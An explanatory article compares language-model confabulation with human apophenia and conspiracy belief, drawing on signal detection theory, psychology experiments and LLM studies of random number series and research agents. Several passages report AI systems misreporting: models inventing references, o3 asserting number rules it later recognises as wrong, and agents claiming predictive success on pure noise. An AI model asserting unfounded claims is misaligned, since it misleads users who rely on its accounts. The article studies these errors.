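# Do language model confabulations share mechanisms with human apophenia and conspiracy reasoning?

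## What are apophenia, conspiracy reasoning and confabulation, and what would a shared mechanism be?

Apophenia is the human tendency to perceive meaningful connections between unrelated things. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent statements that nothing supports, a fault that looks similar from the outside. Psychiatrists, philosophers and computer scientists have all remarked on the resemblance, but they disagree about how far it goes.

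Someone watches a coin land heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, tails, and says that it comes up in pairs, though that sequence has a one in 256 chance, like every other sequence of eight tosses. Someone else notices that a minister cancelled a trip the day before a bridge collapsed, and that the bridge's inspector had retired the same month, and concludes that officials planned the collapse. In a third case, this one real, *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that three OpenAI models of the time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview, gave plausible but untrue references when asked for the standard academic references on a technical topic.

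In all three cases, the conclusion is more orderly than the evidence. But the coin-watcher can see all the evidence and reads too much into it, while the models filled in information they didn't have. The bridge theorist does some of both.

### Apophenia

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word "apophenia" in a 1958 book on the onset of schizophrenia. He meant an "unmotivated seeing of connections" together with a feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* (Ritunnano and Bortolotti, 2021) describes the sequence he had in mind. It begins with trema, a tension like an actor's before going on stage, in which everything seems about to mean something. Apophany follows, when the meaning arrives as a revelation and the tension lifts. The original concept therefore includes a rewarding experience. A comparison with language models has to leave that experience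 out, since it can only cover reports and the processes behind them.

Psychologists have since applied the word to healthy people too. *The neuromodulator of exploration*, a review of dopamine's role in personality, treats apophenia as a trait that varies across the general population and is associated with seeing meaningful patterns in noisy or random images.

To measure it, researchers need a number. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, define illusory pattern perception as a difference:

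illusory pattern perception = perceived strength of a relation − strength that the evidence supports

A positive value means that the observer, human or machine, reports a relation more strongly than the display warrants. The definition's usefulness depends on how well the experimenter sets the second term. The definition also identifies a kind of error that fact-checking would miss. The coin-watcher reports every toss correctly, but the rule connecting them has no support.

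Apophenia does not always lead to delusion. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines a delusion as a false belief that a person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. Someone who sees a pattern in coin tosses but drops the theory after twenty more tosses has experienced apophenia without delusion. Falsity matters less than this definition suggests. Ritunnano and Bortolotti point out that "people are all judging me" could well be true and still be a delusion, because the person has no adequate evidence for it.

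### Conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory explains an event by the secret, coordinated action of a group. In *How conspiracy theories are defined*, Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026) collected 107 definitions from the academic literature. Of these, 84% mention intention, 75% a coalition and 72% secrecy. Only 36% require that the plotters mean harm, and only 9% include bad reasoning or weak evidence as a criterion.

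On the neutral definition, some conspiracy theories are true. *Conspiracy Theories* gives the example of the Gunpowder Plot of 1605, in which Guy Fawkes and others did conspire to blow up the English Parliament. *Some problems with particularism* objects that nobody uses the term this way. The standard account of the September 11 attacks also alleges a secret plan by a group, but ordinary speakers do not call it a conspiracy theory. Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton, whose definition is quoted in *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs*, take a middle position in which a given conspiracy theory may be true, but conspiracy theories as a class are more likely to be false than other beliefs.

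The neutral definition of a conspiracy theory is safer for comparing minds and machines because it doesn't imply that any person or model who endorses one has made a mistake. Conspiracy reasoning means inferring a hidden plan from coincidences and gaps, and it is faulty only when the evidence doesn't support that inference. It differs from conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to accept such theories, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. It also usually differs from delusion, because people share conspiracy theories with each other, whereas a person's own community typically rejects their delusion.

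### Confabulation

*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a patient, Henry, whose memory failed after damage to the frontal part of his brain. When asked how long he had been married, Henry said four months, though it had been thirty years. When asked how he could have four children, he said they were adopted, which was false. His first answer filled a gap in his memory, and his second defended the first. He was sincere both times, which distinguishes confabulation from lying.

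Older definitions required confabulations to be false. Bortolotti prefers to call them ill-grounded, because someone without access to the evidence may still be right by accident. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* likewise argues that the same confabulatory process can produce an accurate memory or an inaccurate one. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, drops the grounding criterion as well. He defines a confabulated memory as one that does not causally depend in the right way on an earlier representation of the event.

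This distinction changes what a test on a model can show. If a model produces a real paper title only because those words tend to occur together, its answer is correct but unfounded, as Henry's would have been if he had guessed thirty years. A score that counts only false answers will miss such cases. It is therefore more useful to define confabulation broadly, as a fluent, unfounded statement that a person or model offers as fact without intending to deceive.

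Plain error is different from confabulation. A traveller who reads out last year's timetable is wrong but has grounds for the claim. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to machines, treating a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text as misinformed rather than confabulating.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During its main training, it processes a vast amount of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. To write an answer,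 the model draws a token from its probability distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. Barros (2025) notes in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* that the model is then building on its own output, and an early mistake can compound.

No step in this loop involves checking a source, so after an author's name and a year in brackets, words that resemble a title are probable whether or not the paper exists.

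Developers then train the model on feedback. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many current systems can also search for documents before they answer, so "a closed loop of words" describes the model alone better than the product.

Researchers can also look inside a model, which represents each token as a long list of numbers while it runs. A feature is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as uncertainty or frequency. To find features, researchers train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the lists. Its encoder turns each list into a new one in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original list from the few nonzero entries. Because so few entries are active at once, each often stands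 for a concept that a person can name. Choosing the name still takes judgement. In the work of Mai and colleagues, GPT-4o proposed categories after seeing which words activated a feature, and human experts made the final decision.

Researchers test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding or suppressing the feature's direction while the model writes and seeing whether its behaviour changes. A label alone does not show that the feature has any effect.

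### Too little discernment, or too low a bar

Signal detection theory separates two faults that can make an observer report too many patterns. The observer may be bad at telling pattern from noise, or may tell them apart well enough but report a pattern on very little evidence.

The observer sees a series of displays, some with a pattern and some with only noise, and says whether each contains a pattern. A "yes" to a pattern is a hit, and a "yes" to noise is a false alarm. Sensitivity is how well the observer tells the two kinds of display apart, and the response criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes. For example, in *A False-Positive Detection Bias as a Function of State and Trait Schizotypy*, Grant, Balser and colleagues (2014) showed 131 healthy people 216 strings of fifteen letters and asked whether they had seen a word. Some strings contained only random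 letters, so reporting a word in one of those was a false alarm.

Where should the criterion sit? Write the evidence as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable this display would be if a pattern were present than if it were noise. Multiplying that ratio by the prior odds of a pattern gives the odds that one is really there. Saying yes is worthwhile when those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged:

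best criterion = (share of noise displays ÷ share of pattern displays) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The observer should say yes only when the likelihood ratio is above this number. The number is higher when patterns are rare or false alarms are harmful.

Now suppose that 10% of displays hold a pattern, and that an observer has 90% hits and 30% false alarms. Over a thousand displays:

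| | Pattern present | Noise only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer says yes | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Observer says no | 10 | 630 | 640 |

The observer catches nearly every real pattern, but only 90 of its 360 "yes" reports (25%) are right.

The usual simplifying assumption is that the strength of the evidence follows a normal curve, equally wide for both kinds of display. On that assumption, this observer says yes whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds about 0.5. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion is 9. Another observer with the same sensitivity and a criterion of 9 would score only about 38 hits, but would make only about 15 false alarms. About 70% of that observer's "yes" reports would be right, and the total number of errors would be below 80, compared with 280 for the first observer.

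The first observer may be reasonable, because a criterion of 0.5 is the best available if missing a pattern is about eighteen times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true for someone listening for a predator or a student taking an exam that does not penalise wrong answers, and perhaps for a model whose training rewards guessing over saying "I don't know".

An experiment in which every display is noise gives a false-alarm rate but no hit rate, so it cannot show which of the two faults an observer has.

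### The dispute over the word

Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word "hallucination" for any model output that is false or unsupported. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) says the term first referred to filling in ungrounded details, sometimes on purpose, and grew to cover a very wide range of failures. Farquhar and colleagues defend the term as a loose label for something important.

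Critics reply that a hallucination is a false perception and that a text model perceives nothing. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) argued that a more accurate metaphor would help researchers and the public understand the systems. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental health disorders. De Boer and colleagues would use "confabulation" for text models and "hallucination" for speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes transcribe words from silence or background noise. The US standards agency NIST has also adopted "confabulation", with a meaning close to what people usually mean by "hallucination". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) says NIST's term covers false content that a system presents with confidence.

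A third camp prefers the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the facts, whereas a liar misrepresents them. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. The best reason for their choice, which the *Primer* also gives, is that a model produces true and false sentences in the same way, and a human judges afterwards which ones are "hallucinations". *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure indifference to truth with an index, and links training on human feedback to greater indifference.

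But indifference is also an attitude. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports Gunkel and Coghlan's reply that advocates of the term "bullshit" use the same humanising language that many of them want others to give up. Gunkel and Coghlan don't object to metaphors, and think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are better ones than "bullshit". In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all three terms because they think none of them helps anyone understand the errors.

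The more damaging confusion is that researchers define "confabulation" differently. Farquhar and colleagues say a model confabulates when its answers are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't, under identical instructions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" only for confident errors that no rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling can correct. If any of these recovers the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The sotorasib error is not a confabulation by their test, because sampling again can produce the right answer. Results about "confabulation" from the two groups therefore concern partly different errors,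 and the broad definition covers both.

### What people and models could share

Barros and de Boer's group look at much the same resemblance and seem to reach opposite verdicts. Barros, in a theoretical paper without experiments, holds that brains and language models err alike because both predict from incomplete information, and that such errors may be inherent in intelligence. De Boer and colleagues find the likeness mainly in observable behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different, yet they too describe both as inference systems working under uncertainty. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. "Shared mechanism" can mean at least four things:

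1. Same behaviour: on the same task, people and models make the same errors on the same items.
2. Same problem and incentives: both must respond on thin evidence, under rewards that make silence cost more than error.
3. Same internal steps: the route from evidence to error passes through corresponding stages, for example an impression of how often things occurred that then stands in for a judgement of how they are related.
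4. Same response to the same intervention: what reduces the error in people reduces it in models, and fails where it fails in people.

Two systems can produce the same output by different mechanisms. A child counting on her fingers and a pocket calculator both get twelve when they add seven and five. People are more tempted to infer a shared mechanism when the output is language. *LLMorphism* (2026) warns against treating similar language as evidence of similar thought. Its main concern is that people will come to believe their own minds work like language models, which is the reverse of the usual mistake of believing that the models think like people. "Prediction" and "gap-filling" are loose enough to describe almost any system that produces output before it has all the facts, so two errors that have only such a word in common are similar only in how they are described.

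When people and language models really do make the same error, the cause can be inheritance or convergence. In inheritance, the model picks up the error from its training text. In convergence, people and models arrive at the error separately because they face the same problem under similar rewards. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah, and de Boer and colleagues note that language models may do the same. This could be inheritance, if the model learned the question along with its usual wrong answer, or convergence, if people and models both respond to the gist of a sentence because that usually works.

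The obvious test is to give people and models new material. If models inherited an error from their training text, it should occur mostly on familiar items and change when developers filter that text. If the error comes from convergence, it should persist on new items and shift with base rates and penalties in both people and models. If the errors are similar only in description, people and models given the same task should fail on different items or respond differently to the same change.

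New items don't fully settle the matter, because a model might inherit a general habit from human writing, such as telling a neat causal story, and apply it to events no one has written about. Both sources can also operate at once. A better experiment keeps the training text fixed and changes the rewards. If unfounded answers become less common as the penalty for a wrong answer rises, the text alone cannot explain them.

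## Why do people see patterns in noise, and does it lead them to conspiracy theories?

Everyone sees some patterns in noise, partly because chance produces more of them than people expect. For example, 46% of all possible sequences of ten coin tosses contain a run of at least four heads or four tails, which looks suspicious to most people. People who are more prone to seeing patterns in noise often believe more conspiracy theories too, but the link is weaker than the early experiments suggested, and there is little evidence that seeing patterns causes the belief.

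### Loss of control

One well-known explanation is that people who feel they have lost control look for order to make up for it. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) tested this in six experiments. In one, 36 people worked on a concept-identification puzzle, and one group received random feedback on their answers. Everyone then looked at 24 grainy pictures, 12 of which contained no object. The group with random feedback reported objects in an average of 5.2 of the 12 empty pictures, compared with 3.5 in the other group. The P value was 0.09, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 9% of the time.

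In another experiment, 25 people recalled a threatening situation that they either could or could not control. Those who recalled lacking control saw figures in an average of 2.9 of ten random dot patterns, compared with 0.9 for the others. They also thought a conspiracy was more likely in some ambiguous stories. In the last experiment, the effect disappeared when people first reflected on a value important to them.

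These effects are large. The gap in the conspiracy ratings was about 0.9 standard deviations. With only 25 people in two groups, a gap has to reach about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant (P below 0.05), so an experiment of that size can detect only large effects. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged the small samples and argued that the consistent results made up for them, but the consistency is a reason for doubt. The ten comparisons their argument depends on all have P values between 0.02 and 0.09. If the effects were as large as reported, some of those values should be below 0.01.

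Later work has cast doubt on the idea that lacking control makes people see illusory patterns. In *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018), Van Elk and Lodder report seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect agents who aren't there. They found no effect of threatened control on any of these, and their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. When they reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis, they found strong signs that journals had published mainly positive results. *Lacking Control* (2011) complicates the idea further, because its participants saw more illusory patterns after lacking control in a bad situation but fewer after lacking it in a good one.

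Van Elk and Lodder doubt that asking people to recall a loss of control makes them feel less in control. This leaves open what a real and lasting loss of control would do.

### Coin tosses and paintings

In *Connecting the dots*, Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) ran five online studies in the United States to test more directly whether people who see patterns in noise also believe conspiracy theories. In the first study, 264 people rated ten sequences of ten coin tosses on a scale from "completely random" to "completely determined". A random number generator had produced every sequence, although the first sequence happened to be symmetrical, with six heads in a row in the middle.

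Participants then rated nine well-known conspiracy theories and a fictitious one about the energy drink Red Bull, which included the claim that its inventor pays food inspectors to keep quiet. The fictitious theory was included because participants were unlikely to have picked it up from friends or the internet. People who saw more order in the coin tosses believed more in both the known theories (r = .37) and the fictitious one (r = .44). The correlation r is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

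The second study tested whether increasing pattern perception would increase belief in conspiracy theories. Some of the 223 participants had to look for a pattern intuitively before guessing the next toss, while the others read a reminder that the tosses were random and independent. The first group saw more pattern (4.0 against 3.3 out of 7) but did not believe more conspiracy theories. Van Prooijen and colleagues report an "indirect effect", in which the instructions raised pattern perception and pattern perception predicted belief. But the link between perception and belief is the same correlation found in the first study, so it doesn't show that making people see more patterns makes them believe more. The researchers accept that the lack of a direct effect prevents a causal conclusion.

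The third study tested whether belief goes with seeing patterns in general or only with seeing patterns that aren't there. In it, 214 people viewed either Jackson Pollock's drip paintings or Victor Vasarely's geometric ones. Seeing patterns in the Pollocks predicted belief in known conspiracy theories (r = .36), while seeing them in the Vasarelys did not (r = .00). This makes it unlikely that believers just give high ratings to everything.

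Careless answers could still explain part of the result. People who click at random average near the middle of every scale, so they score above most people on scales where most answer low, and below most people where most answer high. Average belief in the supernatural and average pattern ratings for the Pollocks were low, while average pattern ratings for the Vasarelys were high. A few random clickers would therefore push the correlation between supernatural belief and pattern ratings up for the Pollocks and down for the Vasarelys, and the actual correlations were .32 and −.31. The conspiracy results are harder to explain this way, because average belief in the known theories was close to the middle of the scale.

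The remaining two studies reversed the order. In one, 401 people read a blog post by a paranormal believer, a conspiracy theorist or a sceptic. Those who read the believer's or the conspiracy theorist's post saw slightly more order in coin tosses afterwards, but not in Pollock's paintings. In the other, 228 people read an article that either encouraged or discouraged suspicion about US government surveillance and the September 11 attacks. Readers of the suspicious version agreed more strongly that world events are connected (4.7 against 4.4 out of 7) and believed somewhat more in unrelated conspiracy theories, though not in the one about Red Bull.

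The experiments therefore give better evidence that conspiracy theories make people see patterns than that seeing patterns makes people believe conspiracy theories. Even the evidence for the first claim is modest. The article explained about 3% of the variation in seeing connections between events, and one of the items measuring this, "Many things that happen in the world are no coincidence", is already close to a conspiracy belief.

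Pure visual noise is a cleaner test than Pollock's paintings, which may contain patterns he intended. Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, showed 278 students ten grainy pictures, six of which contained no object. Students who were more inclined to see objects in the empty pictures believed more in COVID-19 conspiracy theories (r = .21) and in the paranormal (r = .14). Ratings of the four pictures that did contain objects were unrelated to either belief. If both scores follow normal curves, a correlation of .21 means that out of 100 people who see more objects than the typical person, only about 57 will also have above-typical conspiracy belief, compared with 50 by chance.

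### Sensitivity, criterion and base rates

Ten pictures are too few to show whether believers are worse at telling objects from noise or just readier to say yes. To find out which, the same two psychologists ran a much larger study, *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception* (Müller and Hartmann, 2023), in which 723 people each judged 200 grey images. Half the people looked for faces and half for houses. The researchers made the images by scrambling 40% to 85% of the information in a photograph, and made pure noise by scrambling all of it.

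In the first 100 trials, half of the images contained a face or house. Before the second 100, participants learned that the share would change to either one in four or three in four. The best criterion falls as this share, called the base rate, rises.

Müller and Hartmann calculated two scores for each person:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

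Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A c of zero means no bias towards either answer, and a negative c means a bias towards yes.

| Change | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 75% instead of 25% | 26% instead of 15% | same for faces, lower for houses | −0.13 instead of 0.15 |
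| Houses instead of faces | 25% instead of 17% | 1.39 instead of 1.76 | −0.05 instead of 0.03 |
| Paranormal belief one standard deviation higher | odds about 10% higher | 0.030 lower | 0.035 lower |
| Conspiracy mentality one standard deviation higher | no clear change overall | 0.028 lower | no clear change |

The link with paranormal belief is clear but small. A 10% rise in the odds would take someone from 22 false alarms per 100 noise images to about 24. Müller and Hartmann describe this as a 9.43% rise in probability, but their model estimates odds. Sensitivity and criterion are both calculated from the false-alarm rate, and a rise in false alarms alone lowers both, so the lower scores are not separate findings. Believers missed about as many real images as other people, so they weren't just saying yes more often to every image.

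Overall, conspiracy mentality had no reliable link with false alarms. A link appeared only when three in four images were real. In that condition, one standard deviation more conspiracy mentality was associated with about 16% higher odds of a false alarm, or about 29 per 100 instead of 26. Belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories followed the same pattern. Müller and Hartmann suggest that people with a conspiracy mentality may be more swayed by the many real images they have just seen. That is plausible, but they did not predict this result or preregister the study, so it needs to be replicated.

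Everyone adjusted too little for the base rate, and believers ignored it no more than others did. Participants said yes when the likelihood ratio was above roughly 1.3 if images were rare and 0.8 if they were common. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best thresholds are 3 and one third. None of the belief measures predicted how far a person shifted their threshold.

People with stronger paranormal or conspiracy beliefs were more confident when they reported an image that wasn't there, and those with stronger conspiracy beliefs also reported it faster. But switching from faces to houses changed sensitivity about thirteen times as much as a one-standard-deviation difference in conspiracy mentality did. The number of illusory patterns someone reports depends much more on the task than on their beliefs.

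### How strong is the link?

Some researchers have found no link. In *Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It?*, Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit (2015) tested whether conspiracy believers have a low prior for randomness, meaning that they start out assuming that few things happen by chance. Someone with this assumption should rate any sequence as less random than other people do.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Coincidence or Conspiracy?* describes three studies in which participants rated strings of twelve Xs and Os from "certainly random" to "certainly not random". The first study had 107 students, the second had 123, and the third had 217 adults online. Conspiracy believers and non-believers gave indistinguishable ratings, and both groups were good at the task. For example, they rated XXXXXXXXXOOX as less random than XOOXOXOOOOXX, which agrees with a mathematical measure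 of the strings' complexity.

Van Prooijen and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that some of the strings were obviously ordered, such as twelve identical letters, so the ratings mixed false alarms with detection of real patterns. This is a fair point, given how much the results differed between the Pollock and Vasarely ratings. The second is that many participants were students, among whom such links may be weaker. This objection is less convincing, because the third study recruited adults online (their education isn't known) and Hartmann and Müller did find a link among students.

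Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also point to a small effect. In CREST's *Conspiracy Theories and Extremism*, Bettina Rottweiler and Paul Gill report an average correlation of .14 between conspiracy belief and cognitive biases taken together. The correlation is .42 with paranormal, superstitious and pseudoscientific beliefs and .54 with feeling discriminated against. People who feel more in control of their lives believe slightly fewer conspiracy theories (r = −.16), so loss of control may matter even though the laboratory experiments failed.

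In *Reasons to Believe*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024) pooled 279 studies with 137,406 participants. Automatic, intuitive thinking correlated with conspiracy belief at .19, or .15 after correcting for publication bias. The need for structure, which Whitson and Galinsky thought led people to see illusory patterns, correlated at only .05 in the main analysis, too small to distinguish from zero. Across all the motives in the meta-analysis, effects in experiments were about half as large as those in correlational studies.

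Neither meta-analysis reports a separate correlation for pattern perception. Given the studies of pure noise, about .2 or less seems a better guess than the .37 to .44 from the first coin-toss study. A correlation of .2 would mean that differences in pattern perception account for about 4% of the variation in conspiracy belief.

### What happens when someone sees a pattern that isn't there?

Evolution may have favoured false alarms where a missed predator cost more than a needless scare, but that doesn't explain how a false alarm comes about. One account starts from the idea that people perceive by combining what they expect with what their senses pick up. In its simplest form:

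perception = w × expectation + (1 − w) × sensory evidence

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and it should be larger when the expectation is reliable or the senses are unreliable. Suppose someone expects a tone of loudness 10, but the room is silent. If w is 0.1, the result is 1, which is probably too faint to notice. If w is 0.6, the result is 6, and the person hears a tone. *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* (Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen, 2024) applies the same idea to sensing another being nearby: unreliable senses and strong expectations together make people sense one who isn't there.

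Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett tested this account in 2017 by training people to hallucinate. They repeatedly showed a checkerboard together with a faint tone, then began to show the checkerboard alone. Some participants still heard the tone. People who heard voices in daily life heard the absent tone more often and more confidently, whether or not they had a psychotic illness. Using a mathematical model fitted to the answers, the researchers estimated that the voice-hearers gave more weight to their expectations.

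This is good evidence about hallucinations because the experimenters created the expectation. Another finding fits the account less well. People with schizophrenia are less prone than others to some illusions that depend on expectations, such as seeing the inside of a hollow mask as a normal face. In a 2019 review, Corlett and colleagues suggested that expectations can be weak at early stages of perception and strong at later ones. That may be right, but it makes the account hard to refute unless researchers say in advance which stage a task tests.

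The strong-prior account of conspiracy theories predicts more false alarms when people expect a pattern and the evidence is poor. Müller and Hartmann's participants did make more false alarms when they expected more images. Dieguez and colleagues' results count against the idea that conspiracy believers expect order in general, but believers could still expect hidden plots. Mao, Zeng and colleagues offer some support for this in *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs*. In a study of 199 people in China, which used a manipulation involving monkeypox, a readiness to see agents at work statistically accounted for the link between feeling threatened and believing in conspiracies by other groups. The analysis has the same weakness as the "indirect effect" in the coin-toss study. Expecting plots would better explain why people keep believing a conspiracy theory than why they adopted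 their first one.

In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed a different starting point, called aberrant salience. Dopamine, a brain chemical, normally helps to mark events as important, such as those that signal a reward. Kapur suggested that in psychosis the brain releases dopamine at the wrong moments, so that a passing car or a phrase in a newspaper seems enormously important. The person then works out an explanation, which is the delusion. This resembles Conrad's sequence of mounting tension, then revelation. On this account the feeling of importance comes before any expectation, so drugs that block dopamine should dampen the feeling first, and the belief should fade later.

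Dopamine's involvement in psychosis is well supported. Drugs that block it reduce psychotic symptoms, and amphetamine, which releases it, can bring them on. Its role in healthy people's odd beliefs is much less certain. Peter Krummenacher and colleagues (2010) gave 40 healthy men either a placebo or levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and asked them to pick out words and faces. Believers in the paranormal favoured false alarms over misses, as expected. But levodopa made believers slightly more cautious about reporting a word or face, and made sceptics less cautious and worse at the task. If more dopamine simply produced more illusory patterns, both groups should have become less cautious.

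The strong-prior account is easier to test on a language model than the aberrant-salience account, because any system that combines expectations with new input could give the expectations too much weight. A model has no dopamine and no known feeling of importance, so aberrant salience could apply to it only as a loose analogy.

Scott Blain and colleagues study apophenia as a trait rather than a process, and expect people who are prone to false positives to make them across very different tasks. In a 2020 paper, they measured false positives in 1,193 people on tasks such as recognising digits and emotions, and in another 195 on detecting sounds and associating words. False positives were more common among people who scored high on openness to experience or on psychosis-like traits, after controlling for intelligence. Blain's summary, *From human apophenia research to AI hallucination mitigation*,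 links the trait to the balance between brain networks that generate ideas and networks that check them.

If the disposition is general, people who make false alarms on one task should make them on others. Van Prooijen and colleagues' fourth study is a rough test of this. People who saw patterns in Pollock's paintings also tended to see them in coin tosses (r = .33). But both tendencies were only weakly correlated with seeing hidden connections between world events (r = .16 and .15), the kind of pattern that conspiracy theories depend on.

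## Do language models see patterns in noise?

Language models often report patterns in random material, but how often depends heavily on how the question is worded. The same model may name a rule for nearly every random number series under one prompt and for few under another that is one sentence longer. For most of the models, this looks more like a low threshold for reporting a pattern than an inability to tell pattern from noise.

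### Random numbers

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models the first five terms of 724 number series and asked for the rule behind each. Some series were regular, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, and others were regular except for one term that was off by one. Another 200 were random, but in half of those each number had to be larger than the last.

Every model found the rule in every series with a constant step. On the 100 fully random series, success rates ranged from 0% for Llama 3.3 to 52% for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The rates were 43% for o4-mini and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are also reasoning models, and 8% for GPT-4.1.

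In one failure that shows what the models were doing, o3 answered that each number in the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 is the previous one with its digits reversed and 29 alternately added and subtracted. Reversing 54 and adding 29 gives 74, but reversing 74 and subtracting 29 gives 18, not 24.

A response to a random series counted as a success if it either said the series was random or named a rule that fitted all five numbers. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 answered that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 and those in even positions rise by 24. This rule fits by coincidence, and a flexible enough rule will fit any five numbers. A measure of apophenia should count the answer as a false alarm. Only 28 of o3's 52 successes were "random" replies, so it named a rule for about 72 of the 100 series.

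Ishikawa and colleagues asked the models to "explain the regularity", which implies there is one. In a second run, they added that a model could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the results for the 100 fully random series. The remaining answers were mostly rules that fitted by coincidence.

| Model | False rule, original prompt | "Random", original prompt | False rule, "random" allowed | "Random", "random" allowed |
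|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 5% | 17% | 83% |
| o3 | 48% | 28% | 6% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 14% | 3% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 17% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

Four models could presumably recognise randomness already, since one extra sentence can't have taught them to. Only Gemini kept naming false rules at the same rate.

Permission to answer "random" also led the models to miss real patterns. The published success rates don't show this because they count "random" as a correct answer for the almost-regular series too. On almost-regular series with steadily growing steps, o4-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 86%, but it called 59% of these series random and correctly described only 27%, down from 64%. Signal detection theory predicts fewer false alarms and more misses when an observer raises the criterion for reporting a pattern. The effect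 was uneven, though, and o3 did about as well as before on series with an almost constant step.

o3 also judged all the answers, and it accepted only 52 of its own 100 on the random series. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that it asserts rules it can recognise as wrong. Without the "random" replies, the figures look worse for o3, since it rejected about 48 of the 72 rules it had named. However, the judging prompt revealed how each series had come about, which o3 didn't know when it answered. The study also had no human participants, and people who are told to explain a regularity may well invent one too.

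### Searching random data for findings

AI agents, models that write and run code over many steps, provide a better test because an experimenter can give them data with weak patterns or with none. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. No predictor was related to the returns in 110 samples, while one predictor explained 1% of their variation in another 80. The agents had to build a forecasting model and state whether it would beat the average of past returns.

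Liu then retested three of the agents with an added instruction to claim success only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% significance level after accounting for every analysis they had tried.

| | False alarms | Real predictors detected | False alarms with 5% rule | Detected with 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 0% | 6% |
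| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| Standard statistical test | 8% | 56% | – | – |

We can calculate sensitivity and criterion separately from these figures. On the 80 most comparable samples without a predictor, the three commercial agents had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.0 to 1.2. Their criteria differed much more, from −0.4 for Terra to 0.4 for Sol, so Terra made many more false alarms than Sol mainly because it claimed success on less evidence. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, had a d′ of only 0.1, which means it could hardly tell signal from noise.

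Liu also loosened the statistical test until it made as many false alarms as each agent. None of the commercial agents then detected clearly more or fewer real predictors than the test, while Qwen detected fewer. Under the 5% rule, Opus detected 45% of real predictors, while a test with the same false-alarm rate would detect about 39%. Sol and Terra overcorrected, since even a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect about 25%.

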